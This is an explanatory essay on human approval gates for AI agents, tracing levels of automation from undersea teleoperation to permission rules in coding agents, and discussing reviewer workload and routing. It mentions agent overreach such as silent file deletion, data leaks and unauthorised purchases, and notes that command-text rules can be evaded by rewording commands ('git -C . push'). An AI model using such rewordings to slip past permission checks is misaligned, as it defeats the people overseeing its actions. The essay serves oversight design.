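# Human approval gates for AI agents: levels of automation, safety and operator workload

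## What an approval gate is

An approval gate holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person explicitly approves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), a review of how developers build agents, reports that most systems in production stop at certain points so that a person can inspect, approve, reject or correct a proposed action, or redirect the work. Engineers described the same arrangement for the remote control of undersea vehicles in the 1970s, and airline pilots encountered a version of it in the cockpit about a decade later.

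An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools. It looks at the current state, plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again, often for dozens of rounds, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Each request to act through software, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email, is a tool call. The agent's language model only writes the request, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result.

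This division of labour makes a gate possible, because the harness can hold a request before running it. An instruction to the model such as "ask before you delete anything" is not a gate in this sense, because the model may misread or lose track of it, and nothing would then stop the deletion. Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish constraints that developers write into a prompt from rules that the harness enforces while the agent runs.

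### From analysis to report

Suppose an engineer asks an operations agent, which looks after servers, to free disk space on a database server that is nearly full. The agent first measures the size of each folder, lists the largest files and finds 14 old database snapshots, each a copy of the database from a particular day. These tool calls only read information, and in this example the harness runs them without human approval.

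The agent then requests a tool call that would delete the 14 snapshots. The gate blocks the call, and the harness stores a proposal, a record of an action that the agent has requested but nobody has executed. The record holds the command, the names of the 14 snapshots and the agent's stated reason. The snapshots stay on the disk while the proposal is pending, whether for a minute or a weekend.

The engineer eventually reads the proposal and decides. Suppose she remembers that one of the 14 snapshots is the only surviving copy of some customer records from before a faulty upgrade. She refuses and tells the agent to leave that snapshot alone. The agent then proposes deleting the other 13, and the harness deletes them only after she approves. The last step is a report of how much space the deletion freed and whether any part of it failed. The engineer needs the report as a record of what happened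 on her authority, and the agent needs it to determine whether the disk now has enough room or it must look elsewhere.

The engineer had asked the agent to free disk space without specifying how, and deleting backups was one of several ways to do it. The gate requires her consent to that particular action. It does not test whether the agent's analysis was right. If she had not known about the faulty upgrade, or had skimmed the list, the same gate would have allowed the agent to delete all 14 snapshots.

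### Why silence means no action

An agent behind an approval gate does not act if nobody answers its request. Suppose it asks an engineer for permission to delete some snapshots. If the engineer is asleep, or the notification went to a colleague who has left the company, the snapshots stay where they are. A message announcing that the agent will delete them in ten minutes unless someone objects looks much like an approval request, but if nobody reads it, the agent deletes the snapshots.

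Computer security adopted the same default half a century ago. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out a principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access unless something grants it. An approval gate extends this principle from access to actions. The paper's glossary also contains a fairly close precedent for the gate, called a "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object. The rule gives people a chance to judge whether the access is necessary, and so discourages abuse.

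"Conservative pattern" is a handy name for the whole design, in which the agent analyses and proposes but never executes without approval, though it is not an established term in the literature. Zhou and colleagues use the term "pre-execution approval", aviation specialists use "management by consent", and many developers use "human in the loop".

An approval gate blocks actions until someone approves them, but the delay can itself cause harm. If the disk fills overnight because nobody approved the deletion of old backups, the database may stop accepting new records, and the gate will have helped to cause the outage. Waiting is safe only if the current situation is tolerable until the reviewer answers. This is usually true when the action is deleting old backups, but not when it is cutting off an intruder who is copying files.

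### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the vocabulary for a person's role in an automated process comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With humans out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without human input or interaction. These three categories apply fairly well to the snapshots.

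| Position of the engineer | What the agent does about the 14 snapshots | If the engineer never responds |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Proposes the deletion and waits | The snapshots stay |
| On the loop | Announces the deletion and goes ahead unless she stops it | The agent deletes them |
| Out of the loop | Deletes them as one step of the task | The agent deletes them, and she had no chance to object |

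An approval gate puts the engineer in the loop, but her real influence may be smaller than that label suggests. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, who warned against an operator who merely rubber-stamps an engagement. The warning applies equally to an approval gate, because an engineer who approves every proposal unread never uses her power to stop a deletion.

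"Human in the loop" is also a looser phrase than the weapons definition suggests. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a legal argument about military AI, notes that it generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement. The phrase is used even more broadly in software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and traces it to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. By that usage, someone who labels training examples is in the loop but has no way of saving a snapshot. A company can therefore say its agent has a human in the loop without having a gate. Asking what the agent does when the human doesn't respond usually shows whether there is one.

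Two other forms of oversight are easy to confuse with a gate on every consequential action. Zhou and colleagues describe post-execution review, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the work continues or becomes final. This suits draft code, which the reviewer can discard, but is of little use after the agent has deleted a backup. They also describe escalation triggers, under which the agent runs on its own until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops to ask. An escalation trigger still leads to a gate, but only for some actions, so the protection depends on the trigger detecting the right ones.

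### From undersea vehicles to permission prompts

The approval gate goes back to remote-controlled undersea vehicles. By the 1970s, undersea work was nearing the depth limit for safe diving, and vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms offered a substitute for divers. But the vehicles were clumsy, communication with them was poor, and no computer of the time could do the work alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share the work, and its ten-level scale of automation put the approval gate at level 5.

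In supervisory control, a person directs a process through a computer instead of working the controls by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explain the term by analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. The human supervisor of a machine plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes where necessary and learns from the experience. An elevator operator who presses the "door open" button to reverse an automatic closing is a simple example.

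In the strict sense of supervisory control that Sheridan and Hennessy define, the computer responds to new information fairly independently, with no more than a blanket authorization from the supervisor. For some or all actions, an approval gate replaces this blanket authorization with a separate decision on each one. The supervisor still plans, instructs and monitors, but must also approve each gated action before the computer carries it out.

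The standard names for this choice come from aviation. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the operator agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. The Airbus A320 is an early example of management by consent, since it does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Management by exception requires more vigilance from the pilot, because a wrong action goes ahead unless the pilot notices it in time and intervenes. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that failures to act or intervene when necessary became more common as automation took over direct control of aircraft and pilots became supervisors, although incorrect control actions became less common.

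*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, 78% of whom said that automation had surprised them at least once. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before it acts, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. These are stated preferences and do not establish which arrangement is safer. They do suggest that people who value a veto over every action will start to give it up when the requests compete with the rest of their work.

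AI agents brought the consent request to ordinary computer users, as a permission prompt that appears before a tool call runs. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, is an influential statement of the practice. The protocol lets a model find and invoke tools automatically, but recommends that there should always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps the recommendation, and both versions leave the form of the interaction to the developer. The recommendation is not binding, and a developer can follow it without requiring approval for every call. Products therefore differ in how much approval they require. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the person who sets it up choose among graduated modes, which Zhou and colleagues describe as running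 from fully autonomous execution to mandatory approval of every tool call.

### Harm and attention

That choice has two drawbacks. The more obvious is that harmful actions can get through. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised financial transactions. They argue that testing before release cannot rule out such actions, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions and so cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. Somebody has to judge the actions as they come up, and a gate gives a person the chance to do so, though Mitchell and colleagues insist that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

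Judging each request also takes time and attention. The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task, hoping to save effort. She now has to follow the agent's actions closely enough to spot a bad step while doing her own work. As requests pile up, reviewers can develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve.

Suppose an agent makes *N* proposals in a week, *D* of them dangerous, and the reviewer refuses a share *c* of the dangerous ones, called the catch rate. Then (1 − *c*) × *D* dangerous actions go ahead. If each proposal takes *t* minutes to review, the reviewer spends *N* × *t* minutes a week. With invented figures of 200 proposals, 4 of them dangerous, a catch rate of 75% and one minute per proposal, the reviewer spends three hours and twenty minutes, stops three dangerous actions and lets one through.

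These quantities affect one another. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each proposal instead of a minute cuts her weekly review time to about 33 minutes, but will probably miss more. Sending her only 50 of the 200 proposals saves as much time as reading four times faster, and may leave her more alert for those 50. But any dangerous action among the other 150 will run without her having a chance to refuse it.

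## The approval gate among Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale lists ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does. The approval gate is level 5, the highest level at which the computer cannot act without a person's agreement. Most later writers quote the condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases that version and applies each level to the 14 database snapshots.

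| Level | Division of the work | The 14 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The engineer finds the snapshots herself and deletes them |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The agent lists every way to free space, from deleting snapshots to buying a larger disk |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few | The agent offers three: delete the snapshots, compress the logs or move old tables elsewhere |
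| 4 | The computer recommends one option | The agent recommends deleting the snapshots and writes out the command, which the engineer may run |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The harness deletes the snapshots after the engineer says yes |
| 6 | The computer acts after a limited time in which the person can veto | The agent announces the deletion and goes ahead in ten minutes unless she objects |
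| 7 | The computer acts and must then report | The agent deletes the snapshots and sends her a message |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if asked | The agent deletes the snapshots, and she learns of it only if she asks |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to report | The agent deletes the snapshots and tells her if it judges the matter worth mentioning |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | The agent deletes whatever it chooses, and she has no part in it |

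The scale combines several variables. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 in how the person consents, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person is told afterwards. Moving from level 5 to 6 changes who makes the final decision on a deletion, while moving from 8 to 9 changes who decides whether the person is told about it.

### The undersea report and its longer table

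The scale was a small part of a 188-page technical report from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Besides the division of work between operator and computer, Sheridan and Verplank covered control hardware, programming languages for manipulators, human operator performance and future research needs. Failures under water were expensive, so they favoured adding modest computer assistance to remotely controlled vehicles and leaving higher-level planning and decisions to people. The levels described how much a designer could hand to the computer without waiting for a fully autonomous robot.

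Sheridan and Verplank's original table ran to three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes it while criticising later authors' treatment of it. Beside each level's description, the table had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. Sheridan and Verplank built every level from the same few elements: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human what happened. They noted in a footnote that other combinations were possible.

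In those terms, the engineer requests options when she asks for disk space. The agent gets the options and selects one, she approves it, the harness starts the action, and the agent tells her the result. The condensed list gives each level one line and describes mostly what the computer does, so it omits most of the human's part in this exchange.

The condensed list also drops the 1978 title's restriction of the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". An agent takes dozens of such steps in one task. The operations agent in the snapshot example works at level 7 or above when it measures folders and at level 5 for deletions. Calling it "a level 5 agent" leaves out the steps it takes without approval, and would be misleading if one of them could do damage.

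### From a recommendation to a report

At level 4, the agent writes a command and the engineer runs it. The agent doesn't need permission to delete anything, so a company can give it a read-only account. The engineer can also edit the command before running it, for example to remove one snapshot from the list.

At level 5, the harness runs the command once she approves it. It must therefore already have the power to delete, and the gate keeps it from using that power until she says yes. A software fault that skipped the gate would delete her snapshots at level 5 but have no effect at level 4. She only has to press a key, which saves time but makes careless approval easier.

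Level 6 replaces the request for approval with a veto window, a period in which a person can cancel an announced action before the computer executes it automatically. The only visible difference from level 5 may be a button marked "stop" instead of "approve", but if the person does not respond, the computer executes the action at level 6 and not at level 5.

The protection a veto window gives depends on its length and on where the person is. Ten minutes is plenty for an engineer at her desk but no use if she is asleep. A week-long window works almost like an approval gate, because she will probably see the announcement, while a two-second window is effectively level 7, because it leaves her almost no time to intervene. The original description of level 6, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version requires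 only a restricted time, so a designer can satisfy it with a window too short to use. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the elements of the 1978 table include no "stop" function, although a veto requires one.

More dangerous actions go ahead at level 6 than at level 5 if the reviewer can't read every proposal before the window closes. If *D* of the week's proposals are dangerous and she catches a share *c* of those she reads, (1 − *c*) × *D* go ahead at level 5. At level 6 she reads only a share *r* of them in time, and (1 − *rc*) × *D* go ahead. The difference, *c*(1 − *r*) × *D*, is the number she would have refused if she had seen them in time. With the earlier figures of four dangerous proposals and a catch rate of 75%, and with half the proposals read in time, an average of 2.5 dangerous actions go ahead at level 6, compared with one at level 5.

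In return, the harmless actions in the unread half also run without waiting for her. If 196 of the week's 200 proposals are harmless, about 98 finish sooner than they would behind a gate. This calculation assumes that she reads just as carefully under both arrangements, which experiments comparing management by consent with management by exception can test.

At level 7 she cannot prevent the deletion, but the computer must report it afterwards. Like any review after the fact, the report helps only if she can undo the action. If the agent had moved the snapshots to a folder that empties itself after 30 days, she could still rescue the one with the customer records.

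Some retellings of the scale lose the distinction between levels 5 and 6. In an online summary that carries the 2000 paper's title, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer at level 5 executes its recommendation "if the human does not intervene". This treats silence as approval, which should not happen until level 6. Levels 6 and 7 of the summary also let the computer act when nobody responds, so no level clearly requires explicit approval before the computer acts. A reader who learned the scale there could build a veto window and believe it was level 5.

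Developers can also move a product from level 5 to level 6 with a single setting. Most systems need a rule for proposals that nobody has answered after a day or a week. If these proposals expire, they count as rejected and the product stays at level 5, but if the harness treats them as approved, the product works at level 6, even though its button is labelled "approve".

### Four stages of one task

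A single number also leaves out how much work a computer does before the gate. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One system can have a different level of automation at each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The operations agent measured folders and listed files without asking anyone, so information acquisition was almost fully automated. Analysis, in which the agent worked out what was filling the disk and which files looked expendable, was automated to about the same degree. The agent and the engineer shared the choice of action, since it picked one remedy and she could accept or refuse it, and only execution had to wait for her.

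By contrast, a script that runs at midnight and deletes every file older than 30 days does hardly any analysis and acts without waiting for approval. The ten-level scale ranks the script above the agent, although the agent does far more of the work that once needed a skilled person.

Much of the appeal of an approval gate is that the agent's profile saves the engineer an hour of searching and leaves the decision to her. But she judges the proposal mainly on information the agent collected. If the agent never opened a folder containing 200 gigabytes of obsolete logs, its proposal will not mention them, and she may agree to delete backups without learning that a safer remedy existed. Johnson and colleagues note more generally that a computer that gathers the options can filter them. If the person has no other way to know what the options are, they doubt that gathering them represents less autonomy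 than choosing among them.

### Why "approver" is the second most autonomous role

A more recent scale, designed for AI agents, seems to place approval quite differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They name their five levels after the role left to the user.

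| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works |
| L4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action |
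| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Approval is level 5 of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The placements differ mainly because Sheridan and Verplank graded a single step, whereas Feng and colleagues grade a whole task, most of which the approver never sees. In their running example, the user asks for a research report. The level 4 agent chooses its own sources and datasets, asks for credentials when it meets a login screen, and asks the user to confirm the report's format before writing it.

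If an L4 agent takes 100 steps and asks for approval of five, those five are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the other 95 are at level 7 or higher. An agent that had to ask about all 100 would be much less autonomous. Feng and colleagues put that kind of approval at L1, the bottom of their scale, where an agent may suggest actions unprompted but does not execute them until the user approves.

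The conservative pattern fits neither role well, because its agent does its own planning, as at L3 or L4, but needs approval for every action, as at L1. The same level number can therefore mean different things on different scales, and "level 5" is the most confusing. On the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for self-driving cars, it means a car that can drive itself in every situation a human driver could. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it means an agent that gives its user no control except an off switch. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it means a machine that acts only after a human approves.

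Feng and colleagues consider an L5 agent that can earn money on its own about as risky as an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The L4 agent would nevertheless appear safer on a test that only measures whether each agent can finish alone. They leave open how to keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping requests, and how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

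They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and sketch a test for it. Evaluators first run the agent with no user, then add approvals, then consultation, until it succeeds at its tasks. An agent behind an enforced gate would stall at its first gated action in the first round, as it should. But in the second round, an agent that asks about five steps and one that asks about a hundred could both succeed, and the evaluators would have to check the record of requests to tell them apart.

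### Whether the levels predict performance

Researchers hoped that a system's level would predict how well people work with it. They usually expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but to leave people worse off when the automation fails. Specialists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. If it held reliably, a designer could estimate an approval gate's benefits and drawbacks from the level alone.

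Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that it holds outside the laboratory. They examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues and found that only four had used participants other than students. They added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the five studies (of airline pilots), declined in another (of military personnel working outside their expertise), and showed no relationship to automation in the other three. Among the nuclear operators, more automation was associated with better awareness of the situation, the opposite of what designers usually worry about.

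Five studies are too few to reject the idea. The comparison method also counts a difference as a tie unless it is statistically significant, so a small experiment can miss a real relationship and be recorded as showing none. Jamieson and Skraaning have their own reservations about the method, and they accept that levels may support useful predictions for simple work that students learn in a few hours. An engineer can need years of familiarity with a system to know whether a deletion is safe, even though approving it looks simple, and in that respect the engineer is more like the nuclear operators than the students.

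They also cite evidence from practitioners. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration described airlines whose cockpit policies began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several abandoned it because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had spent several meetings reviewing the levels with colleagues asked whether anybody found them useful, and nobody said yes.

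The defence of the levels has been partly practical. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, David Kaber, the engineer whose paper they were answering, conceded that individual experiments conflict but still considered the levels handy. He was reluctant to discard them until researchers could offer designers something better. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) calls for descriptive accounts of how people respond at different levels, from which researchers could build more detailed frameworks. Jamieson and Skraaning see little reason to expect that more detail will improve predictions that have been unreliable for decades.

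In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's worries about its use in design. When Jamieson and Skraaning renewed their criticism in 2019, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that failing to find an effect of the degree of automation (DOA) was not a proper test of the trade-off. That is a fair objection to a claim of disproof, but it gives little help to someone who needs to know how many bad deletions an engineer will catch, because without a proper test the model's prediction is also unconfirmed in complex work.

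### What a single dimension leaves out

Johnson and colleagues raise a separate objection that would apply even if the predictions were good. They argue that designers should study interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other, and that a level number gives no information about it. They also distinguish two senses of autonomy that the scale combines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The operations agent is highly self-sufficient, since it could clear the disk alone, but it has very little self-directedness for deletions.

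Their alternative is to list the dependencies between the person and the computer at each step. In their worked example, a person approving an action needs to know the action, the computer's reasoning and its level of confidence. The computer needs the person's approval and any constraints on what it may do. In the snapshot case, this list exposes flaws in two prompts that are both at level 5. One shows the engineer a command with no reason, and the other accepts only yes or no, so the engineer can't tell the agent that one snapshot is off limits.

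They are less persuasive when they fault the four-stage model for ignoring interdependence. The stages separate kinds of work that the ten levels mix, and they show fairly quickly that the engineer relies on the agent's search. A designer can use the stages to find a dependency and then use Johnson and colleagues' method to describe it.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the ten levels put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, which implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts them on separate axes instead. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to approve its release. A piano has high human control and low automation, and a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman wants designers of complex systems to aim for high levels of both. One of his examples is surgical robots,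 whose automation lets a surgeon make finer incisions.

An agent with an approval gate can sit in that corner. If a better model analyses the disk more thoroughly, the engineer keeps her full authority over the deletion and may exercise it better. But the trade-off that Shneiderman wants to escape remains at the final step, because no harness can both wait for her approval to delete the snapshots and finish the job while she sleeps. His second axis covers human control in general, and approval is only one form of it. For example, a setting that keeps deleted files for 30 days also gives her control, without requiring her attention on the day.

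He has less support for treating computer autonomy as the central goal of the 1978 scale. Johnson and colleagues note that Sheridan and Verplank expected more sophisticated computers to take over some human functions, place greater demands on others, and increase the need for good interaction between people and machines.

Sheridan replies that critics mistook the purpose of the scale. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* he explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the original paper to guide system design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan himself criticizing the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

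This answers the critics on the 1978 table. It works less well for the version most people quote, which comes from the 2000 paper Sheridan wrote with Parasuraman and others. They offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent, proposed criteria for the choice, and gave examples of recommended levels. Readers who met the ten levels there had good reason to take them as design advice.

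## Deciding which actions wait for approval

Few developers want a person to approve every step an agent takes. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Routing is the decision whether an action runs at once, is blocked or goes to a person. Of the 21 production agent systems that Wang, Li and Tian examined, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 let users write rules in advance.

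### Never rules first, a person last

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes routing in three stages. The harness first checks a tool call against the never rules, which block any matching call unconditionally. Otherwise, it checks the allow rules, which let low-risk actions run without a prompt. Calls that match neither set of rules go to a person.

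Suppose the operations agent's harness has a never rule for the folder that holds the live database and an allow rule for measuring folder sizes. The harness checks never rules first, so it blocks a request to delete the live database even if someone has added an allow rule for every command on that disk. It then checks allow rules, so the agent can measure another folder without approval. Deleting old snapshots matches neither rule, so the harness sends the engineer a proposal. It does the same for any action that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

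Many products also let developers write explicit ask rules, but products differ in which rule takes precedence when several match. Suppose a developer allows every command of Git, a program that tracks versions of code, but adds an ask rule for "git push", which sends the code to a shared server. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the push triggers a prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, and would prompt as well. Docker's agent software checks allow rules before ask rules, so the push would run without a prompt. A developer who copied the rules from one product to another could remove an approval gate without noticing.

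A drawback of the strict order is that a Claude Code rule denying every command for Amazon's cloud also blocks a harmless listing command, even if a narrower rule allows it. The only way to make an exception is to narrow the broad rule.

Agents can also join several commands in one line, as in OpenAI's example of adding files to Git and then deleting everything on the disk. Codex and Claude Code both split simple chains like this and check each part separately, so permission for the first command does not cover the second. But the rules match the text of a command, and the same command can often be written in another way. Anthropic warns that a rule against "git push" misses "git -C . push", and recommends a sandbox, an environment with technically enforced limits, for restrictions that must hold.

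Users also add rules as they work. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can often answer "yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for future sessions on the same project. Wang and colleagues object that these answers only widen what an agent may do, since no product they examined had a principled way to narrow it again. Claude Code limits the problem somewhat by offering the option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

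### Reversibility and impact

Huang and Zhou decide which rule an action deserves by asking whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which sorts actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead while the operator is kept informed, which is roughly level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Anything high-risk or irreversible needs approval. The operations agent's work might divide as follows.

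| Action | Can the engineer undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a folder | There is nothing to undo | None | Autonomous |
| Compress old logs | Yes | Slight | Autonomous |
| Restart a reporting service | Yes, after a few minutes' outage | Moderate | Notify |
| Delete 14 snapshots | No | Possibly severe | Approve |
| Email customers about an outage | No | Moderate to severe | Approve |

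Taken literally, the AWS rule would require the engineer to approve the permanent deletion of every temporary file. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues for a narrower test, under which reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is insufficient if its outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples of irreversible actions include emails to outsiders, payments and changes to live databases. On this view, a deletion that carries no such risk can go ahead without a person's approval.

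A command's reversibility and impact depend on the circumstances. The same delete command is harmless for 13 of the snapshots but harmful for the one with the only copy of some customer records. A harness that checks only the command and the file names cannot distinguish these cases. The developer can sometimes make an action reversible, for instance with the 30-day folder for deleted files.

Sorting actions can save a lot of attention if the dangerous ones cluster in a few classes. In the earlier invented example, reviewing 200 proposals at a minute each took the engineer about 67 minutes for each dangerous action she stopped. Suppose 40 of the 200 are irreversible and include three of the four dangerous actions. With the same 75% catch rate, reviewing only those 40 would stop 2.25 dangerous actions a week on average, at about 18 minutes each. Reviewing the other 160 would stop another 0.75,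 at about 213 minutes each. Those 160 actions are reversible, so repairing an occasional mistake will often take less time than reviewing them all to find it.

### Classes that are too coarse or too fine

A class of actions is too coarse if the actions in it need different rules. If "delete a file" is one class, an allow rule puts the customer records at risk, and a never rule stops the agent from clearing temporary files. An ask rule avoids both problems but sends the engineer every trivial deletion to approve. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier a burden to maintain. With a separate rule for each folder, someone has to revise the list whenever the server changes.

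Fine-grained rules can also easily fail to match the commands they were written for. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that lets an agent download files only from the code-hosting site GitHub. If the agent puts an option before the web address, the rule no longer matches. When an allow rule fails this way, the user usually just sees an unnecessary prompt. The failure is more serious with a never rule, because the command passes to the later stages, where a broad allow rule may let it run.

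A language model can help sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label each tool from its name, description and list of inputs. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model agreed with human labellers on the main action for 90% of tools but on the complete set of actions for only 69%.

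Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have let through. Sending the model's less confident answers to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model was highly confident in its other mistakes, so this fallback didn't catch them.

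The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, and the model might make fewer errors on an ordinary set. But the model labelled whole tools rather than individual calls. A tool that can run any shell command gets the same label whether the agent uses it to list files or to erase them.

### Calls, batches, plans and milestones

Routing rules also have to specify how much work one approval covers. The engineer might approve a single call, a batch of similar calls, a plan for the whole job, or the result at a milestone before the agent continues.

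| Unit | What the engineer approves | What she can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | The deletion of one snapshot | Harm from a series of calls that look safe one by one |
| Batch | One command that deletes 14 snapshots | One bad item in a long list |
| Plan | "Remove old backups, then compress the logs" | A wrong file name in a command the agent has yet to write |
| Milestone | The state of the disk after the clean-up | Damage that the agent has already done |

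The original proposal grouped 14 snapshot deletions into one batch, which spared the engineer 13 prompts but meant she had to refuse the whole batch to save one snapshot. If she had instead approved a plan to "remove old backups", she might never have seen the list. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, meaning a specific value in a tool call. Approval at a milestone comes after the actions have run, so for anything irreversible it only notifies the user.

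A plan does let the engineer redirect the work before the agent has spent an hour on it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan and confirming any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. In the disk example, she would approve "remove old backups" first, then the list of snapshots.

An experiment on agents that operate websites and programs for a person supports combining the two. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on the live web under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan. However, these strategies did not improve participants' success at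 intervening as much once such an action was visible.

A plan therefore seems to prevent problems better than it prepares people to spot them. Participants' accounts suggested that they intervened when they recognised that a moment called for judgment, and that having the controls to intervene was not enough. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that involving people as much as possible does not by itself make oversight effective.

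Holding smaller units for approval need not stop the whole job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests suspending only the work that depends on the held action's output. While the deletion waits, the agent could compress logs, then check the disk again before deleting anything.

### When users write their own rules

Most of these designs are meant for developers who can write rules about commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found few that required little user effort while also having formally specified rules and reliable enforcement. Commercial agents tended to offer review by another AI model as the only alternative to constant approval requests. Plain-language standing rules seem to offer another alternative, because the user decides once about actions such as spending or deleting, and the harness applies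 the decision to every tool.

Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

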